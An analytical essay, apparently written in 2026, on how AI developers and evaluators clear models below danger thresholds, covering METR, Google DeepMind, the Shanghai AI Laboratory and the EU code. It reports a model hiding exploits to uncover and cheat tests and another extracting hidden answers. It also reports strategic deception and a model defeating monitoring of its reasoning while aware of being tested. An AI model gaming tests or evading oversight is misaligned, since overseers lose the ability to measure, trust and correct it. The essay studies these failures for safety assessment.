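METR can put an upper bound on a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails. A model that solves half of the 10-hour tasks and none of the 30-hour ones has a horizon near 10 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500, so METR gets only a lower bound. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning readers that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

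METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. Under its November argument, a model passes only if there is evidence that its horizon is below 20 hours, and a suite that becomes unreliable at 16 hours can hardly provide that evidence for a leading model. The suite can still clear a weak model, because a model with a one-hour horizon will fail many of the tasks.

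In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

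| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| As successes | Over 270 h | Not given in METR's summary |

The same choice had moved the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For Sol, it changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Sol's estimate is under 20 hours only with the usual rule, and even then the interval extends to twice that. METR considered none of the three estimates for Sol a robust measurement.

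METR's usual rule of counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what a model like Sol can do, because the model may have been able to do the task but found an easier way to get the score. Finding and exploiting a fault in the test is also a skill that would be useful to a system trying to escape its owner's control.

METR had no usable score, so it compared Sol with existing models. Based on the long-term trend in AI and Sol's results on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

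This is a weaker kind of clearance than the one in November. It depends on independent reasons for thinking the existing models safe in this respect, and METR had some, including months of public use. But METR could establish only a lower bound on the horizon of Mythos Preview, the obvious model to compare with. METR also changed its question from a tenfold speed-up in November to full automation for Sol. By METR's own account, full automation is at least as demanding.

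OpenAI had another way to reach the same result. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol did not reach High in AI self-improvement. If that was right, and if every model at Critical is also at High, then Sol was below Critical too. METR's opinion adds an outside view of the conclusion, though it relied partly on scores OpenAI supplied.

### Does one scale order the abilities?

METR's inference depends on its own version of nesting, in which any AI that could speed up research tenfold or replicate on its own could also solve at least half of a set of 20-hour software tasks. This is more likely if AI abilities rise together, so that a model's level in one area largely determines its level in others. Anthropic's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks relied on much the same idea.

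The statistics support a common scale within software. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could solve, and human working time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. These figures probably make the scale look better than it is. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours, so almost any two models will get similar results on the shortest and longest ones. A high correlation across the whole range is therefore weaker evidence about the tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which determine its horizon.

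In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how the time a task takes humans translates into difficulty for an AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, while elsewhere difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

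This makes projections less reliable, because growth in one part of the scale is a poor guide to growth in another, but it is no reason to expect slower progress. According to the estimates Lee lists, the best horizon rose tenfold, from 4 to 40 minutes, in the 21 months between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. In the next 14 months it rose 18-fold, to 12 hours, through the part of the scale that Fithian found harder.

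How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR had people fix problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 20 hours might therefore take an insider one to four. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This supports METR's argument, because researchers at an AI company are insiders, and a model with a 20-hour horizon is further from replacing them than it would be if they worked at a newcomer's pace.

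Task length is a weaker guide to difficulty outside tidy programming problems. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The study added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

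The same unevenness appears in a contest where volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimated that the AI was cheaper than human researchers only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

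None of this breaks nesting, which would fail only if a model were good at the dangerous activity and bad at long programming tasks. METR has found the opposite, with programming ahead of judgement. If AI is best at programming, a model that cannot manage a long programming project is unlikely to manage a messier one, so a short time horizon is better evidence of safety than the imperfect correlations suggest. For the same reason, a long time horizon is poor evidence of danger.

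Most critics of the measure argue that it overstates what AI can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks AI can do at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. If they are right, a long horizon is not good evidence that AI is about to replace researchers. Their objections would not weaken a clearance based on a short horizon, and METR's 20-hour limit would be cautious.

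The inference is weaker when people supply the judgement that AI lacks, a possibility METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking in its Risk Report. METR argued in 2025 that a tenfold speed-up requires nearly full automation. That may well be true, but it leaves open a speed-up of two or five times, which a time horizon below 20 hours would not rule out.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

METR now looks for that speed-up inside companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying how much AI is accelerating a developer's progress, what incidents have occurred inside the company, and whether its agents could get away with serious harm. METR still evaluates individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its most direct evidence on automated research came from an investigation at Anthropic from August to the end of October.

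METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but warned that this share was very uncertain and that the true speed-up might be from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, so they might overstate the real improvement.

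In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. Yet METR's 2025 threshold was a tenfold speed-up of researchers, not of progress. Taken literally, the staff's answers would put Anthropic over that threshold, while the index does not directly measure researchers' speed-up. Before using the threshold again, METR would have to say whether it applies to researchers' speed or to the rate of progress.

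The investigation also shows that the 60-day allowance, which may have suited OpenAI in 2025, would have been too small for Anthropic a year later. One of Anthropic's internal models had finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR reported, more than three months later. At a doubling time of four months, horizons grow by a factor of 1.4 in 60 days and about 1.8 in 100 days.

Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Within days, Anthropic disclosed in its share filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. People were still directing the work, and METR found that AI mostly assisted them. A developer can evidently meet that threshold while its models are still poor at the judgement that full automation would need.

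Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern if the danger is acceleration itself. The public still has to rely on trust, as it did with OpenAI's assurances in 2025, but METR has now seen the evidence and does not have to assume the company's account is true.

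## Warning lines below the threshold at Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

METR's 2025 assessment allowed for how much OpenAI's models might improve over the following six months. Google DeepMind builds a similar allowance into its own tests. It sets an *alert threshold* below the capability threshold and examines any model that reaches it more closely. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a leading model stays under the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the capability threshold.

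This works only if the tests measured the current model's ability accurately and the next models improve by less than the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. To guard against sudden progress, Google DeepMind also runs its tests when it detects a significant jump in ability. It did so in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tries several lines of reasoning in parallel.

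### Critical levels, tracked levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 since April, uses three kinds of line. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

| Line | What it marks | What Google DeepMind does when a model reaches it |
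|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model, or one soon after it, may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Examines how close the model is and prepares a response |
| Tracked capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and adds safeguards in proportion |
| Critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Does the same, writes a safety case and protects the weights more strongly |

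Tracked levels are new in version 3.1. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, that these levels are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. A model at a tracked level may already be dangerous, whereas one at an alert threshold may be harmless itself but a sign that dangerous models are coming.

Google DeepMind has so far set only two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for stealth. The CBRN levels are a good case for nesting, because the tracked and critical levels both concern people with low to medium resources and differ only in how much harm those people could do. A model that helps them cause severe harm can presumably also help them cause less. But the levels are hard to tell apart. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework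 v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff objects that Google DeepMind does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

If a model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, Google DeepMind will consider it "to pose an acceptable level of risk". It reasons that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to scenarios of significant or severe risk.

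That reason does not hold in every area. Cyberattack and harmful manipulation have critical levels but no tracked ones, so a model could contribute substantially to significant cyber harm without reaching any level, and its risk would still count as acceptable under the rule. Google DeepMind says it may add tracked levels for other risks, and cyberattack would be an obvious place to start. The rule also leaves out alert thresholds, so a model's risk can count as acceptable even when the model exceeds one.

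### How wide the gap has to be

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover all the progress between two rounds of tests. If an ability doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest for software time horizons, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months. The alert threshold then has to be below 59% of the critical level if tests are three months apart, and below 35% if they are six months apart.

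Google DeepMind published full results for Gemini models in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, about three months apart. Its glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels, which sounds too close if abilities grow at anything like this rate. Under the framework, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the gap inadequate.

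### Lighter checks for later versions

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. Later versions that owe their basic abilities to the same original training run count as the same model, and they need another full assessment only if both of these conditions hold:

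- The version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better.
- Google DeepMind believes the improvement could seriously undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

To decide, staff look at the version's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shorter versions of the danger tests. They compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not simply with the one before. This avoids the problem Anthropic recognised in its biology tests, where small gains from model to model can add up unnoticed.

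The second condition makes sense for a model far below every line, since even a large improvement might leave it harmless. For a model near a line, staff have to judge whether an improvement matters before running the tests needed to find out. General benchmarks may be a poor guide, because even closely related abilities can improve at different rates. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA but showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

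Google DeepMind also relied on lighter checks within that release. It ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and only limited extra tests on the final one. It also ran its stealth tests on the earlier version, which all the outside testers used too. Google DeepMind had concluded from its general tests that the final version was not materially more capable. That is probably right, but the outside testers' agreement is only indirect evidence about the model customers use.

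Gemini 3.1 Pro received a full evaluation three months later even though it was based on Gemini 3 Pro. It had significantly outperformed that model on a range of benchmarks.

### What the Gemini tests found

Four consecutive Gemini models, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyberattack. The table covers the latest three. Its last column gives average scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches the performance of a human-written reference solution.

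| Model | Alert threshold for cyberattack | Alert threshold for CBRN | Alert threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached; 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | Reached; critical level undecided | Not reached; 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Reached; 11 of 12 solved | Not reached, under a revised framework | Not reached; 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Reached; more capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Not reached; 1.27 |

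After Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place, tested more often, and prepared harder tests. It expected models to outgrow its 12 hard challenges, which each cover a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known weakness. With an outside firm, it built 13 new challenges that are more realistic and simulate whole attacks in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the new challenges, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level.

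This test directly measured something close to the dangerous ability, so it is much better evidence than a score on single skills. But the test was small and the results were preliminary. If the 13 challenges are a fair sample of such attacks, a model that could complete up to 21% of such attacks would still have at least a 5% chance of completing none of the 13.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 single-skill challenges, but it used an unintended shortcut on two of them. Experts judged that it could probably have solved both properly, and Google DeepMind counted them as solved. Under its usual rule, METR would have counted them as failures. Google DeepMind's choice is safer for a warning line, because an error leads to extra testing rather than to wrongly clearing the model.

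More computing did not change Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber result. Its Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google DeepMind accounted for cost, and showed no sign of greater ability even with a large budget.

In 2025, Google DeepMind had separate critical levels for cyberattacks that a model carries out largely alone and for help to human attackers. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that the tests of autonomous attack could not rule out the second danger, because people might get significant help with parts of an attack that the tests did not cover.

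In biology and related fields, the alert threshold led to safeguards before Google DeepMind had reached a verdict. Eight internal and seven external experts tried to get help from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with specific attack scenarios, and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind could not tell whether the model had reached the critical level, so it released the model with filters, monitoring, a procedure for disabling abusive accounts and an internal safety case. After further analysis, the company concluded that the model had not reached that level. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 similarly about ten weeks earlier. A warning line ought to work this way, with safeguards ready while the developer is still uncertain.

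### A warning line for AI research

The RE-Bench results are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on average 27% above the human reference solutions. On one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Yet Google DeepMind placed the model below the alert threshold without giving a figure for it.

In November, Google DeepMind had argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress. That argument is reasonable when the score is low, but 1.27 is hardly low. The model may well be far from replacing a research team, because the benchmark's tasks are short and well defined, unlike real research. But then the reassurance comes from the limits of the test and no longer from the model's score.

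The score rose by 8% from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro and by another 22% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it could rise by 22% again before the next tests, a warning line at 1.5 would give enough warning if the dangerous level were about 1.8, but not if it were 1.7. Outsiders know neither the warning line nor the dangerous level, so they can't judge whether the gap between them is wide enough.

Google DeepMind used the same benchmark to rule out two critical levels for Gemini 3 Pro. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro could not substantially accelerate progress because it was below the warning line for automation.

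Automation is probably the harder of the two, and Google DeepMind recommends stricter security for it. As with Anthropic's two research levels, a model might accelerate the work without automating it, so the inference holds only if the warning line for automation is low enough for such a model to reach it. Google DeepMind had drawn the same conclusion more cautiously for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, answering "likely no" when assessing whether the model had reached the equivalent level, whereas it answered no for Gemini 3 Pro.

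Version 3.1 also lets Google DeepMind use the pace of its own research as evidence. Google DeepMind argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it need not worry that they will get more out of the model. Its own pace is more direct evidence of acceleration than a benchmark score. But a model reaches the level only after it has accelerated progress, so Google DeepMind still needs a warning line if it wants to act before then.

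### Raising the line

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may raise an alert threshold that a model has crossed, but only after judging that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

The cyber results are a good reason to allow this. If four models in a row trigger a warning and none proves dangerous, the warning no longer helps staff distinguish between models, and they may stop taking it seriously. Google DeepMind could replace it with a higher warning line based on the harder challenges, which are a better test. For example, the first completed multi-stage attack could trigger the new warning.

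The worry is that a developer with a product to release decides what counts as "distant". The framework sets no figure for it, doesn't limit how often the company may raise a line and doesn't require outside agreement. Outside experts take part "as needed". After the company raises a line, the next model could stay below it and avoid the extra examination that the old line would have triggered. If each decision to raise a line had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of three decisions was wrong. A shared mistake, such as a poor understanding of how attackers work, could make all three wrong.

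The CBRN results show how hard it can be to tell a better threshold from a weaker one. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's critical level covered significant help to people with few resources that substantially increased their ability to cause mass casualties. In September, the company changed it to cover help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the new alert threshold, although Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the old one and did no better on the biology tests described above.

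Google DeepMind said the revised framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company had some evidence that the danger was limited. Experts who tried to misuse Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time in gathering public information, and Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomized laboratory trial that included an earlier Gemini model. It kept its CBRN safeguards, so a mistake would have done less damage. But readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new threshold. Testing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think against the new threshold would have separated the two effects.

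Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that it could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users little help and sometimes made them do worse. A warning line based on untrained users would miss the time saved by trained ones. The wider wording, which now includes people with medium resources, is an improvement in this respect.

### Stealth below research ability

Google DeepMind's lowest level for AI research and misalignment, called the tracked level, measures something different from the critical levels above it. A model reaches the tracked level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The critical levels concern the acceleration and automation of AI research.

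Google DeepMind calls this a "tiered approach" and treats the tracked level as the point where risks from misalignment may begin. But research ability does not obviously require stealth. A model that is excellent at designing training methods might know little about how Google DeepMind monitors it, and could reach a critical level without reaching the tracked one. A low stealth score therefore cannot show that a model is below the research levels. The rule on acceptable risk requires a model to be below all the levels, so a low stealth score is not enough to satisfy it. However, staff could wrongly assume that models reach the tiers in order, and put off the research tests while models still do badly at stealth.

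The order makes more sense if the concern is a model that sabotages research. Such a model would need stealth, and greater research ability would let it do more damage. But the critical levels also cover people who steal or misuse a model and the effects of very rapid progress on society.

The tracked level has almost the same wording as a former critical level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google DeepMind tested models for it with a set of challenges. In one, an AI customer-support agent can finish more work by breaking company rules, but loses points if an occasional inspection catches it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of surroundings and 1 of 4 on stealth. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were uneven, and Google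 DeepMind judged the model to be below the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind had a second level, for models that could undermine human control even when people monitored their outputs and written reasoning. It cleared both 2025 models of this level without a separate test because the level was "strictly higher" than the first. This inference is sound, since a model that cannot evade more basic oversight cannot evade people who read its reasoning. The main doubt is whether the tests for the first level were good enough.

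Version 3.1 has no counterpart to the second level. It moves the first from critical to tracked, but with firmer duties. In 2025 the misalignment levels were exploratory and had no explicit rules for accepting risk. A model at the tracked level now needs periodic assessments that also cover high-risk uses inside Google. The GovAI staff member calls this arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but finds its definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show whether a model has reached it.

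Google DeepMind also relied on the stealth results when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and awareness. This argument depends entirely on the model lacking those abilities, so it weakens as later models get better at them.

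### Gemini 4 Argon

Argon, the latest Gemini model, announced on September 30, 2026, makes both stealth and test scores harder to judge. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. Google DeepMind's abandoned second level concerned roughly this ability. Argon is also much more aware than earlier models that it is being tested, and Mowshowitz finds evidence both for and against this awareness affecting its results. If it does, a score below a warning line might partly reflect how the model behaves when tested.

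Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical and tracked CBRN levels separately. According to Mowshowitz, the company could not rule out in its overall summary that the model had reached various thresholds. Google DeepMind's practice, as described in 2025, is to apply safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

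Google released Argon in stages. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that trusted cyber defenders received it first, including a version without cyber safeguards. Before the broad release, Google was strengthening safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, and it had monitors that could stop the model while it worked.

### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

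The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, also places a warning line below its danger line, but it applied the scheme to other developers' models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from seven developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. The danger line, called a red line, marks an outcome the Laboratory considers unacceptable. The warning line, called a yellow line, marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to that outcome. Each scenario is defined by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat and what the model can do.

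The lines create three zones. Developers may release a model in the green zone routinely if they keep monitoring it. For a model in the yellow zone, they must strengthen safeguards and control the release. For a model in the red zone, they must suspend development, release or both. The Laboratory calls yellow lines early warning indicators, but they work more like Google DeepMind's tracked levels than its alert thresholds, because crossing one requires stronger safeguards, not just closer examination.

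| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |
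| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The Laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line. For cyberattacks, this follows from the yellow-line results if every route to the red line passes through one of the listed scenarios. For biology and chemistry, the conclusion had to rest on something other than the yellow-line results, because the Laboratory could not show that most models were below even that line. It said that further claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

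The Laboratory was right not to rule out the yellow zone on this evidence. The tests covered whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols and what they knew about biological and chemical hazards. The Laboratory rated the risk from hazardous knowledge higher than the risk from troubleshooting, so a developer that ran only the troubleshooting test would have got a more reassuring result. The knowledge tests also took account of how often models refused to answer, so a model could score well and still have a dangerous ability. Thirteen of the 18 models have public weights, which means people can train them to stop refusing.

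A model can cross a yellow line without becoming more capable, because the line depends partly on the setting. A model rated green in a chat window might be yellow when a user gives it tools and network access. A developer that relies on a green rating has to repeat the assessment when either the model or the setting changes.

Models can also move steadily towards a line without changing zones. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattack, but all of them were still in the green zone. The ratings covered only models available by July 10, 2025. Less than 14 months later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cyberattack.

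## Recording, inheriting and withdrawing clearance under the European code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have their own rules about what to record when they clear a model. All three have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the few developers of the most advanced models. Meta is not on the list of signatories.

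That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, does not discuss whether a pass at a lower tier clears a model at a higher one, but its rules affect how a developer has to justify that inference and when it has to reconsider it.

### What developers have to write down

Signatories write a framework explaining how they assess and accept risk, and a Model Report applying it to a particular model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. A scheme with only OpenAI's High and Critical levels would not meet this rule for GPT-6 Astra, because the model has already reached Critical for cyberattack.

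| Record | Main contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Tiers and the reasons for them, safeguards planned for each tier, forecasts of when the developer will exceed the highest tier it has reached | Final at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | Evaluation results, elicitation methods, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, reasons for accepting the risk, safety margins | Due by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
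| Technical documentation | Architecture, evaluations and safeguards | Kept for at least 10 years after release |
| Incident records | Causes, harm and response | Kept for at least 5 years |

The tiers are "fixed in advance" only in a weak sense. Two weeks before release, a developer will usually have seen many of the model's test results, and it can revise the tiers later if it explains the change in a changelog. The Code makes it harder to move a threshold quietly, but a developer can still move one after seeing how a model scored.

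The Code gives no figure for the safety margin, and Anthropic had already dropped its own. Developers must allow for improvements after the test, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose earlier passes proved too optimistic should widen its margin.

Developers must also keep track of the key decisions in their assessments and show them to the regulator on request, but the ten-year rule does not clearly apply to these records. They may be the most important records for a tier cleared by inference, because test results can show years later that a model passed at the lower tier, but not why the developer thought this settled the higher one. The Model Report should contain that reasoning if the developer wrote it out in full.

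### Excluding a risk with a less advanced method

Developers normally have to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. An introductory clause in the Code allows less advanced methods if the risk can be "conclusively ruled out" with them. Samwald and colleagues do not say how certain a developer has to be.

This exception applies to a whole risk, such as cyberattack, rather than a single tier. If a model does not pass at the lower tier, its developer has not ruled out the risk, so it cannot use the exception to test the higher tier with less effort. The exception can help only if the model passes at the lower tier and the developer argues that it is too weak for any tier.

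Even a good pass may not be enough. In the earlier invented example, passing a good lower-tier test left a 0.15% chance that the model had the higher ability, but a 7.5% chance that it had the lower one. Both abilities belong to the same risk, and 7.5% is too high to rule that risk out. Taken literally, the exception might never apply, since failed attempts cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. It makes more sense to reserve it for models that fail much easier tasks after serious elicitation.

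The Code also requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from a model as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and for some higher tiers those attackers are states. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including the time to design them and analyse the results.

Developers may run lighter tests between full assessments, much as Google DeepMind does for later versions of its models. Depending on the results, they might have to test more thoroughly.

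### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one, which the Code calls a *safe reference model*. If the new model poses no more of a given risk than the older one, it counts as *similarly safe or safer* for that risk.

| Model | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reference model | It was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the Model Report to the regulator |
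| | The developer of the new model knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards |
| | There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable |
| New model | The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm |
| | It scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk |
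| | No known difference in design, tools, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially |

If the new model meets these conditions, the developer is excused from:

- having independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk before release;
- giving outside evaluators free access for that risk after release;
- publishing a summary of the Model Report;
- updating the Model Report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.

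The developer still has to run its own evaluations, write the report, monitor the model and report incidents, so the exemption saves less testing than its name suggests. It mainly reduces outside scrutiny, which leaves fewer people who could notice if the comparison was wrong.

The benchmark condition is also hard to apply. Suppose a new model is as capable as the reference model, and the developer runs ten benchmarks with independent random errors. The chance that the new model scores no higher on any of them is about 1 in 1,000. If the developer ignores differences of up to two standard errors, the chance rises to 79%, but this tolerance will also hide some real gains. Samwald and colleagues also ask for a "sufficiently wide" safety margin against measurement error, which makes the condition harder to meet. Developers need to choose the tolerance before they see the scores. Anthropic compared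 Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview in biology and found that the newer model did better on two tests. To claim this exemption, Anthropic would have had to argue that those gains did not matter.

A similarly safe model may still have a dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4 was on sale before July 2025 with extra protections against biological misuse, so it could serve as a reference if Anthropic had no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model with the same scores but weaker filters would not qualify. A model that does qualify inherits the judgement that the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place, but it is not cleared to go without them.

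Another weakness of older reference models is that they qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reported that the AI Act's rules become enforceable for existing models only in 2027. Until then, a developer can compare a new model with one that the regulator has limited power to act on, but must justify the choice in the new model's report.

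If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped. That is a long time in this field, since OpenAI's first Critical model in cyber came just under seven months after its first High one. If the developer has reason to think the newer model's own risks are unacceptable, it must act without waiting for the six months to end.

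The Code's security rules do not require a developer to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. This comparison does not show whether either model is safe.

### Inheriting a clearance and inferring one

To infer a clearance, a developer reasons that a model without the lower-tier ability presumably lacks the higher-tier one too, as OpenAI did with o3 in cyber. Inheriting a clearance instead involves comparing two models at the same tier, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol.

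An inferred clearance is wrong if the model has the higher-tier ability without the lower-tier one, or if the lower-tier test fails to detect the ability it measures. An inherited clearance is wrong if the older model already had the dangerous ability, or if the comparison fails to detect an improvement in the newer model.

A developer can use both methods in succession. It infers that model A is below the higher tier, then clears model B because B resembles A. Model B has the higher ability if A had it too, or if B has gained it:

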